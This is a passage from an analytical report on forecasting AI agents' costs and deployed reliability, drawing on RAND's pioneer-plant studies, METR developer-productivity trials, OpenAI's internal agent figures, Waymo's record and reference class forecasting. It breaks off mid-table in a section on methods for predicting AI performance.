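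| Raise acceptance from 60% to 75% | $22.67 |
| Halve the checking time | $15.83 |

A hurried checker will miss more errors, which could cancel the $12.50 saving that makes halving the checking time look like the best option. At $200 per error, the saving disappears if the share of accepted results that contain an error rises by about six percentage points.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of acceptance. Agents often fail repeatedly on the same tasks, and then retries waste money. If the agent in the example always succeeded on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, and the company gave up after three attempts, each accepted result would cost $51. The formula also assumes that someone checks every result, and it leaves out the cost of connecting the agent to the company's systems. If the connection costs $100,000 and the agent delivers 20,000 accepted results before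 the company replaces it, the connection adds $5 to the cost of each result.

### Repair as the counterpart of waste handling

Someone has to deal with an agent's wrong results, just as someone has to deal with a chemical plant's waste. RAND's waste score helped predict a plant's output, but its correlation with cost growth was only −0.06, so trouble with waste evidently did not cause companies to underestimate construction costs. It might have raised operating costs, which RAND did not study. An agent's mistakes are likely to add to its operating costs.

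A person can often repair a rejected result instead of sending it back to the agent. If a repair costs *m*, and every repaired result is then acceptable, the cost becomes:

cost with repair = *r* + *c* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

If repairs cost $20 each, the buyer in the example pays $2 + $15 + 0.4 × $20, or $25 per result, compared with $28.33 for retries. Repair is cheaper whenever *m* is less than (*r* + *c*) ÷ *a*. Repair also works on tasks the agent would fail every time.

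How long a repair takes depends on the type of failure. METR's reviewers estimated that fixing code that had passed its tests would take 26 minutes, a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the average task. But that estimate covers only the agent's better work. When an agent has misunderstood the request, an employee may find it quicker to start again, and will already have spent time reading the failed attempt.

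### Measured costs of running and checking

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index give a rough upper limit on the running cost per success. If Claude Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, each success cost about $950, well above the average project's value. The limit for Opus 4.8, which had the usual $50 budget, is about $600. Actual spending may have been lower, but these figures exclude the cost of the human evaluators.

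In software, the main evidence on checking comes from company records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review.

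However, the firms did not finish significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects the firms completed, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The tasks did not appear to have become larger, a change that could have hidden a real gain.

For example, if a team's reviewers can check 100 changes a week and accept 60% of them, the team finishes 60 changes a week. If an agent doubles the number of changes written, the reviewers can still check only 100 a week, and the rest wait in a queue. If the extra changes are worse and acceptance falls to 50%, the team finishes 50 changes a week, ten fewer than before.

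The study assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly, which is hard to verify. But data from a different source are consistent with its findings. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers continued to produce more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output. These are a vendor's figures, and they don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

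### METR's forecast and outcome in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that recorded how much time people expected AI to save and how much it actually saved. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

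The programmers forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, but it increased their working time by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had reduced it by 20%. On average, outside experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had forecast 38%.

These figures allow a rough comparison with RAND's cost growth ratio. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, so 100 hours of work without AI would cost $15,000. The same work with AI would cost $11,400 based on their forecast and $17,850 based on the outcome. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.64, or 0.55 to 0.75 given the uncertainty in the outcome. That is close to RAND's average for estimates made before the end of project definition, though the similarity may be a coincidence. The calculation covers only labour and assumes that the forecasts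 for work without AI were right on average.

The programmers were wrong about how AI would affect their work, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for tasks done with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, about the same as for tasks done without it.

Checking and repairing the AI's output explain part of the result. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for the AI. The trial is not a sound basis for estimating a modern agent's cost per accepted result, because the programmers directed the AI closely and the models are now old.

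### Later trials of developer productivity

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. The plausible ranges run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new recruits, so AI may have had no effect on either group's working time.

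The researchers consider these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who valued AI highly. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

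Forecasts may still help a company decide where to use AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that difference is real, the programmers had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up.

Studies without random assignment give much larger numbers. METR (2026) examined 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and had an AI model estimate how long the successful work would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent. METR treats them as a loose upper limit on the gain in productivity, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One employee would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled tasks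 without AI. Using AI for such tasks saves a company no money, because it would not have paid for them otherwise.

People's own estimates are also high. Respondents to a METR survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group (METR, 2026), perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

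METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which programmers couldn't choose their own tasks. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model cut the labour needed by almost half, at least on this task. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show how much time either model saves compared with unaided work.

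### Defining an agent project

RAND's definition score suggests what a company should settle before trusting an estimate of an agent's cost. The table adapts the four kinds of site information to the warranty agent, using RAND's ratings from 1 to 4.

| For a plant | For an agent | Early estimate for the warranty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the plant and supporting units | Named systems that the agent will use | 2: the team has listed them but has not tried the contractor's booking system |
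| Soil and water conditions | Condition of the data | 3: the team assumes that customers send clear photographs |
| Environmental requirements | Permissions | 3: the team assumes that the agent may issue refunds |
| Health and safety requirements | Reviewers and their standard for accepting work | 4: the estimate leaves them out |

The average is 3. If the team has only an outline design, which also rates 3, the total is 6, as in the plant example. RAND's coefficients are not valid for agents, so the team cannot use this score to predict how far the cost will exceed the estimate, but it can still use the scoring to find omissions. For instance, naming the reviewers would have prompted the supplier's customer to ask who would spend 15 minutes on each result.

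METR's trials did not compare well-defined projects with poorly defined ones, so they do not show whether defining a project well improves forecasts of an agent's cost. The first trial gives some reason to doubt it, because the programmers were wrong about whether AI would save them time even though their work was close to fully defined by RAND's standard. They knew their systems, data and reviewers extremely well, and had made an average of 1,500 changes each to their projects.

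Programmers who had used Cursor before also slowed down by a similar amount, and the group still believed at the end of the trial that the tool had saved them 20% of their time. A complete list of systems and reviewers can help a company include every cost in its estimate, but the company also has to time the checking and count the rejected results.

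## What happens to reliability after launch

The reliability gap changes over time, so a forecast of it needs a date. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks in the first month and 90% a year later. A company that hires temporary staff to handle the failures needs to know both figures and roughly how quickly the success rate will rise from one to the other.

### The start-up curve of a pioneer plant

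The plants in the RAND study averaged about 40% of design capacity in their first three months and about 63% in months 7 to 9. Merrow and colleagues report only a marginal gain after that, but the 72% average for months 7 to 12 would require about 81% in the last three months. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy. Either way, output rose substantially in the first nine months.

The spread between plants did not narrow over the year, so the bad plants were not just slower to reach the same level. Merrow and colleagues thought that better operating practices might raise output a little after 12 months, but that a plant still running badly by then had serious problems and needed substantial new investment.

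*Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess, 1985), a later RAND study, found that companies typically took four or five years to fix the basic problems of innovative process plants. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), a study of continuous steel casting, measured start-up from the first good unit until the plant regularly ran at full capacity. By that definition, a six-year start-up was not unusual for a plant with a new process.

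A slow start can do lasting financial damage. Merrow and colleagues calculated the price that a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant would have to charge to earn a 15% return over 20 years. The price was under $40 a barrel if the plant always ran at 85% of design capacity, but over $50 if it ran at 30% for three years and at 90% after that.

### Learning from earlier plants

Merrow and colleagues expected a second plant to do much better than the first if the company waited until the first was operating, passed on what it learned to the designers, and resisted adding new improvements. A developer could follow the same rules with the second version of an agent. The third rule is probably the hardest to follow, because developers like to fix known faults and switch to a newer model in the same release. If results then get worse, nobody knows which change was responsible.

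Companies learn little from the passage of time alone. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found that learning across 37 chemical products depended on the industry's cumulative output and investment, not on the number of years elapsed. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* examined 221 specialty chemicals made by one large company. Cost reductions tracked production experience most closely where the company had taken specific initiatives, especially process research, and production experience had generally not prompted that research.

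Both studies concern prices or costs, but they suggest that an agent's first 5,000 tasks matter more for reliability than its first year, and that even those tasks will not help much unless someone studies the failures.

Keeping the original technical staff on the project also helps. Merrow found in the IPA records that keeping the same lead engineer was critical to a new plant's first-year output, while changing the project manager had no discernible effect. Merrow also advises keeping the original researchers available until start-up is over. The equivalent for an agent would be to keep its developers on the project for the first months of real use, though many firms would rather move them to the next one.

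### Replacing parts of an agent

A developer can change an agent's instructions, tools or model in days and copy the change to every customer, whereas a chemical company that has bought pumps of the wrong size has to order new ones and shut the plant to fit them. If the warranty agent keeps confusing two washing machines with similar names, the developer can correct the agent's instructions and have the correction in 200 shops the next day.

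Agents should therefore close some gaps much faster than plants do, but not those caused by problems outside the developer's control. For instance, no change to the agent will make customers take clearer photographs, and only the repair contractor can fix its booking system if it cannot cancel visits.

Replacing the model can also cause new failures. Suppose the warranty agent handles 900 of 1,000 typical claims correctly. A new model fixes 60 of the 100 failures but fails on 20 claims that the old model got right. Reliability rises from 90% to 94%, but a third of the 60 failures are now on claims that the shop's staff had learned to trust the agent with and may have stopped checking.

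Pan and colleagues found in their interviews that switching to a newer model can break an agent's instructions, software and tests, because developers fit these to the behaviour of one model. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Teams also avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the work after every upgrade.

Each replacement also makes earlier evidence less useful. If a company checks 100 tasks a week and changes the model every 13 weeks, it checks 1,300 tasks per model. Even if it finds no serious errors, it can only conclude that they occur in fewer than about one task in 430. It will never have enough evidence on a single model to rule out an error rate of one in 5,000.

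The ChatGPT forecasts by Williams and colleagues showed that the previous model's record is still a sensible starting point but cannot guarantee that any particular failure will remain rare.

### Failures that appear late

Some failures go unnoticed for months, so the first reliability figures from deployment are often too high. In a study described in IPA's *Avoiding Early Operability Problems in Industrial Projects*, plant operators found engineering or construction errors after start-up in about half of the projects. Those projects ran 11% worse on average than the rest.

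Pan and colleagues describe a similar delay with insurance agents, whose developers learn of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approval of patients' treatment. Suppose such an agent handles 1,000 cases in January. By the end of the month, its owner knows of 50 failures and reports 95% reliability. If the owner discovers another 50 failures from January by April, the corrected figure for January is 90%. The owner might then wrongly conclude that the agent got worse in the spring. Measuring each month's reliability after the same delay, such as 90 days, avoids this mistake.

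### OpenAI's internal agents

No one has published a start-up curve for agents across many companies. The closest substitute is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Reduction in failures |
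|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

The agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but they still failed more than half of them. If the failure rate kept falling by 30% every seven months, the success rate would reach 95% in about four more years. It may well get there sooner, since agents' time horizons have been growing faster than they used to. The calculation mainly shows that when a success rate starts low, it can double without eliminating most of the failures.

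Coding agents' estimated success rates for 1 August to 18 October also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

This variation makes the trend harder to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If 20% of the tasks were monitoring and 80% were writing that code, overall success at the published rates would be about 36%. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring, raising it to 60% of the tasks, overall success would rise to about 57% with the same agent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

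OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. A failed attempt sets a researcher back relatively little, especially when several agents are running at once, but a company whose agent pays refunds could not tolerate a failure rate near 54%.

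These figures come from real work, so they measure deployed reliability, at least for expert users inside the company that built the agents. They are not enough to calculate the reliability gap, because OpenAI's estimates have no demonstration score for the same kinds of task.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have the longest record of any autonomous system in moving from demonstration to public service. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In October 2015, one of its cars drove a blind passenger through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, mostly with an employee at the wheel. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020, five years after the Austin trip.

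Even then, the service covered only part of one metropolitan area. California did not allow Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023, and Waymo did not take ordinary passengers on freeways until November 2025. The company moved from demonstration to service by starting in a small area with wide roads and good weather, then slowly relaxing the limits.

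Within those limits, the safety record is very good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo's own figures for 96 million miles, up to June 2025, show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo employees also wrote the 56.7-million-mile study, but it passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

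The comparison used human drivers in the same cities, so easy streets alone cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not show how the cars would perform in places Waymo has avoided, such as cities with heavy snow. Fatal crashes are so rare that 96 million miles is too few to establish a lower death rate, as implied by Kalra and Paddock's calculation of 275 million miles.

A low crash rate is also different from reliability, since a taxi that stops and waits for help is safe but has not completed its trip. When a power cut put traffic lights out across part of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

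Waymo's cars share software, so they share faults and repairs. In June 2024, after one car hit a utility pole in Phoenix, the company recalled 672 cars by updating their software. A chemical company that had repeated a design error across several plants would have had to rebuild each one.

### How a smaller job improves the score

The owners of many of the worst plants in the RAND study permanently lowered their official capacity. A plant designed to make a billion pounds a year runs at 50% of capacity if it makes 500 million. Lowering its official capacity to 550 million raises that figure to 91%, even though the plant's output stays the same.

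An agent's owner can do the same by giving the agent less to do. Suppose a supplier promises a shop that its agent will complete 90% of 1,000 warranty claims a month. In practice, the agent completes 95% of the 400 simple claims and 50% of the 600 complicated ones. After a month, the shop gives the complicated claims back to its staff.

| | Claims given to the agent | Claims completed | Reliability | Share of the original 1,000 completed |
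|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's promise | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| First month | 1,000 | 680 | 68% | 68% |
| After the cut | 400 | 380 | 95% | 38% |

The agent now appears to do better than the supplier promised, although it completes less than half as many claims. The decision is sensible, since the shop has only 20 failures to deal with instead of 320. But comparing the 95% with the promised 90% wrongly suggests that there was no reliability gap. The last column avoids this mistake by showing the agent's reliability multiplied by the share of the original work it still does. This is the closest equivalent to a plant's output as a percentage of its original design capacity.

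A survey by Pan and colleagues gives some idea of how narrow agents' jobs are. It drew responses from 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, and its main results are based on the 86 whose agents were in production or in pilots. Of the 60 who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 47% said fewer than five and 68% said about ten at most. Research prototypes ran for substantially longer.

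An agent succeeds more often on shorter jobs, even if the agent itself hasn't improved. If each step works 98% of the time and the steps fail independently, an agent completes 90% of five-step jobs but only 67% of 20-step jobs. A company that demonstrates an agent on 20-step jobs and deploys it on five-step jobs could therefore see the agent's success rate rise after launch.

The interviews suggest that teams set these limits deliberately. In 16 of 20 case studies, the developers laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. One agent that investigates software incidents can write reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. In five cases, the difficulty of connecting an agent to older systems and meeting their security rules limited what it could do or where the team could use it.

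The survey did not follow the same agents over time, so it cannot show how many began with a larger job. Some teams may have planned a narrow job from the start, in which case their agents did not fall short of what was promised. The answers are also more than a year old, and companies may let newer models run longer.

### The agents that nobody counts

Cancelled projects distort the record in the same direction. Suppose ten companies each buy an agent with a promised reliability of 90%. Five of the agents achieve 85% and five achieve 55%, so the average gap is 20 points. If four of the companies with the 55% agents cancel them, the six agents still in use average 80%, and the gap appears to shrink to ten points even though no agent has improved.

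Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so their findings leave out agents that never got that far. The RAND sample may have a milder version of the same problem, because it required a year of production records, which a plant abandoned after a few months might not have had. Merrow calls plants that never ran successfully "walk-away" plants, and found them most often among highly innovative plants that handled mixed solids. A study that leaves out such plants will underestimate the risk for the kinds of projects most likely to fail.

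General Motors owned Cruise, one of the main driverless taxi companies. Cruise and Waymo received permission on the same day to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A passenger can use Waymo's current crash rate to judge how safe Waymo is, but anyone predicting in early 2023 how driverless taxis would perform would have had to include both companies.

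## Making and testing a forecast for a new agent

A buyer can forecast a new agent's reliability by defining what the forecast covers, correcting the demonstrated success rate, finding out how comparable agents performed, and adjusting for whatever is unusual about this one. Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to handle invoice disputes. The agent reads a customer's complaint, finds the invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, decides who is right, and either issues a credit or explains why it won't.

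### Defining the forecast

The wholesaler should settle four things before launch, because changing any of them later could create or hide a gap.

| Item | Decision for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task | All invoice disputes that customers send by email |
| Standard of success | An accounts specialist would have made the same decision for the same amount |
| Date | Disputes from the third month after launch, graded 90 days later |
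| Human help | None. A dispute that the agent passes to a person counts as a failure |

If the wholesaler allows human help, the forecast also depends on how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how to decide whether an agent is fit for deployment, used a clinical benchmark in which agents could pass cases to human reviewers. It assumed a success rate for the reviewers instead of measuring it, and that assumption alone made any target above 90% impossible to reach.

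### Correcting the demonstrated rate

Suppose the supplier advertises 98%, the success rate of its best version on the disputes used to tune it. The wholesaler asks for a test on new disputes, and that version succeeds on 380 of 400, with one attempt at each. The demonstrated rate is now 95%, with a plausible range of about 92% to 97%.

The 400 disputes should all be different. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

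variance = (*B* + *W* ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

Here *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs of each. *B* measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and *W* measures how much luck affects a single run. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error due to luck. For example, if an agent always succeeds on nine-tenths of disputes and succeeds half the time on the rest, running 40 disputes ten times each gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Running 400 disputes once each costs about the same and gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Neither test gives a reliable forecast if its mix of disputes doesn't match the mix the agent will face in deployment.

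The wholesaler should also ask whether the supplier has already lowered its figure to allow for deployment. Merrow and colleagues warned of a similar problem with cost estimates. Some firms had begun adding allowances based on RAND's results, so an evaluator who applied the RAND equation to those firms' estimates would count the same overrun twice.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people forecast badly when they focus on the details of their own plan. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, working out how their outcomes varied, and deciding where the new project belongs in that distribution.

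Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to need another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in the first estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

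The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the Department for Transport, covers 355 rail projects. Half of them exceeded their basic cost estimates by at least 19%, and a fifth by at least 60%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would therefore add 60% to the estimate.

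Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the usual forecasting methods on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. According to the consultancy's report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a useful class, though the consultancy holds a large database of past projects and so has an interest in promoting the method.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, which is a serious difficulty for new agents. If the wholesaler is replacing an old invoice agent, the old agent's deployed failure rate is a sensible starting point, as it was for OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour. Otherwise the wholesaler might use the supplier's earlier agents or other companies' document-handling agents. Narrowing the class may leave only three agents, but broadening it may bring in agents that do quite different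 work. Either way, the class has to include cancelled agents.

### An equation for the agent's own features

RAND's straight-line equation can predict output below zero or above 100%. An equation for agents can avoid this by predicting the log-odds of success. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a 95% success rate has odds of 19. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, here 2.94. Any log-odds value converts back to a success rate between 0 and 100%.

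logit(deployed) = logit(demonstrated) − *b*₀ − *b*₁ × (new steps) − *b*₂ × (share of unobserved conditions) − *b*₃ × (untidiness)

The first coefficient, *b*₀, is the loss in deployment even for a familiar agent. The share of unobserved conditions is the fraction of the test that did not come from real operation. Untidiness is the deployment's score for untidy work minus the demonstration's.

Suppose the invoice agent has three new steps: reading handwritten corrections on delivery notes, interpreting discount clauses, and entering credits in customers' own payment systems. The developer invented or simulated 60% of the test conditions. Untidiness is 1, because orders sometimes change while the agent is working, which never happened in the test.

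Nobody has measured the coefficients. The values in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Adjustment | Deduction | Log-odds afterwards | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rate | | 2.94 | 95% |
| Loss common to all agents | 0.5 | 2.44 | 92% |
| Three new steps | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 60% of conditions unobserved | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 1.06 | 74% |
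| Untidiness of 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.56 | 64% |

The forecast is about 64%, a gap of 31 points. The deductions would give the same result in any order, but each one lowers the success rate by more percentage points when the rate is closer to 50%. A single new step lowers a 95% rate by less than two points and a 50% rate by more than seven.

The result depends heavily on the invented coefficients.

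| Coefficients | Forecast | Failures per 1,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| All halved | 85% | About 150 |
| As assumed | 64% | About 360 |
| All doubled | 14% | About 860 |

A manager could not plan staffing with a range that wide. The warranty agent had three new steps, 53% of its conditions unobserved and five extra points of untidiness. If it had also scored 95% in its demonstration, the equation would forecast 20%. That is probably far too low, partly because the measures of unobserved conditions and untidiness overlap.

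A perfect test score has infinite log-odds, so the forecaster should first add half a success and half a failure, which turns 39 out of 39 into 98.75%. The forecast has no term for project definition, because RAND used it to predict cost overruns, not output. Project definition still affects the result, because a team that has not settled which systems the agent will use can only guess the number of new steps. With five new steps instead of three, the forecast for the invoice agent falls to 49%.

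### Combining the two forecasts and stating a range

Suppose the wholesaler finds 25 comparable agents that lost an average of 1.5 in log-odds between demonstration and deployment. Applying the same loss to the invoice agent gives a forecast of 81%, well above the equation's 64%.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version of reference class forecasting that can reconcile the two. The forecaster makes an estimate for the individual project and then moves it towards the class average. The less reliable such estimates have been, the further it should move. In log-odds, the calculation is:

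loss = class average + *r* × (equation's loss − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the equation's past predictions and the actual losses. The equation deducts 2.38 in total for the invoice agent, so an *r* of 0.4 gives a loss of 1.85 and a forecast of 75%. An untested equation has no past predictions, so *r* should be close to zero and the forecast close to 81%.

The wholesaler can also get the range from the class. If the losses of the 25 agents had a standard deviation of 1 and followed a bell curve, about 80% of similar agents would lose between 0.22 and 2.78. The wholesaler should then forecast 81%, with an 80% range of 54% to 94%. That range is still wide, but the manager can see from it that the company might have to handle about 60 to 460 failures in every 1,000 disputes.

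A small demonstration can create almost as much uncertainty by itself. Nadgir and colleagues give a plausible range of 83.1% to 98.6% for agents that succeeded on 37 of 39 tasks. After the average loss of 1.5 in log-odds, the range becomes 52% to 94%. For the wholesaler's test of 400 disputes, the same calculation gives 73% to 87%.

### Testing the equation

A fair test needs forecasts that nobody can revise once the results are known. Two people should score each agent separately before launch and give their scores to someone outside the project. Scoring before launch avoids the hindsight that may have biased RAND's waste score. The developer should not see the forecast either, because a team that learns which steps look risky may fix them, which would help customers but make an accurate forecast look wrong.

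The people who grade the outcomes should not know the forecast or whether a case came from the demonstration or deployment, and they should apply the same standard to both. Mixing in some disputes that employees handled would show how often the graders reject competent human work.

The researchers should then fit the equation to one group of agents and test it on later agents from different developers. If they divided the agents at random, two agents with the same model and tools could be in different groups, which would make the equation look more accurate than it is. The test agents should be later ones because a coefficient that fits this year's models may not fit next year's.

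Researchers should add every agent to the study when its developer scores it, not when it succeeds. If a company cancels an agent after six weeks, they should grade the work it did in those weeks. They should also report how many agents never launched, since those have no deployed success rate.

The equation has to predict the deployed rate more accurately than two simpler forecasts. One sets the deployed rate equal to the demonstrated rate, and the other subtracts the same average loss from every agent's demonstrated rate. If the invoice agent succeeds on 75% of disputes in deployment, each forecast's error is the difference between its predicted rate and 75%.

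| Forecast | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rate alone | 95% | 20 points |
| One fixed discount | 81% | 6 points |
| The equation | 64% | 11 points |

The equation easily outperforms the demonstrated rate as a forecast, but so would almost any discount if most agents lose reliability. The equation should therefore also be compared with the fixed discount, which is harder to outperform. Counting new steps and scoring untidiness is worthwhile only if it reduces the average error across many agents by more than chance would explain. The stated ranges should also be tested by checking that about 80% of agents fall within their 80% ranges.

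### How many deployments a test needs

No public dataset appears to combine agents' demonstrated and deployed success rates with scores for novelty, so someone would have to collect the data. The survey by Pan and colleagues is one of the nearest sources. In it, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, but the survey does not pair demonstrated and deployed success rates.

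A standard approximation shows how many agents the researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

number of agents = (2.8 × *s* ÷ (*b* × *d*))²

Here *b* is the coefficient, *d* is the standard deviation of the factor among the agents, and *s* is how much agents with identical scores differ in log-odds. The table uses an assumed *s* of 1. Its first two values of *d* are the standard deviations among RAND's plants, which were 1.6 for new steps and 37 percentage points for known balances.

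| Factor | Assumed coefficient | Assumed spread | Agents needed | Agents needed if the effect is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New steps | 0.3 | 1.6 steps | 34 | 136 |
| Unobserved conditions | 0.8 | 37 points | 90 | 358 |
| Untidiness | 0.5 | 1 point | 31 | 125 |

These numbers are minimums, because factors that tend to occur together are harder to separate. The researchers would also need a second group of agents for the test. If the equation's errors were three points smaller on average than the fixed discount's, and that difference varied by ten points between agents, the second group would need about 87 agents, bringing the total to roughly 180.

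Even 180 agents may not be enough, because agents from one developer tend to succeed or fail together. If each developer contributed ten agents whose results had a correlation of 0.3, the 180 agents would provide only as much information as about 49 independent ones. It would be better to recruit one or two agents from each of many developers. Grading 100 tasks for each of the 180 agents, at 15 minutes per task, would also take 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

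Hess and colleagues wanted only four to six more projects to adapt RAND's method to power stations, but they already had equations from a related technology. For agents, the fixed discount is the realistic starting point. Under the same assumptions, 25 deployments would be enough to show that agents with a 95% demonstrated rate average between about 74% and 86% in deployment.

### How well existing methods predict AI performance

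Researchers have made more progress in predicting which test questions a model will get right. They often measure the accuracy of these predictions by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for predicting whether an AI model will answer a question correctly. A language model rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and atypicality (how unusual the question is), using scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. The ability of the AI model being tested, on each scale, is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A statistical model then predicts from the question's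 ratings whether the AI model will answer correctly. The researchers tested the method on 15 models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied coding agents with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different questions. Their equation also uses log-odds:

logit(success) = ability of the model + ability of the scaffold − difficulty of the task

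They estimated difficulty from the problem description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. The equation for the invoice agent has a similar form, in which new steps and untidiness add to the difficulty.

| Method | What the method had not seen | AUC | AUC of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ADeLe | Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| ADeLe | Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.50 |
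| Item response | Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Item response | Combinations of a known model and a known scaffold | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Item response | Whole benchmarks | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.64 |

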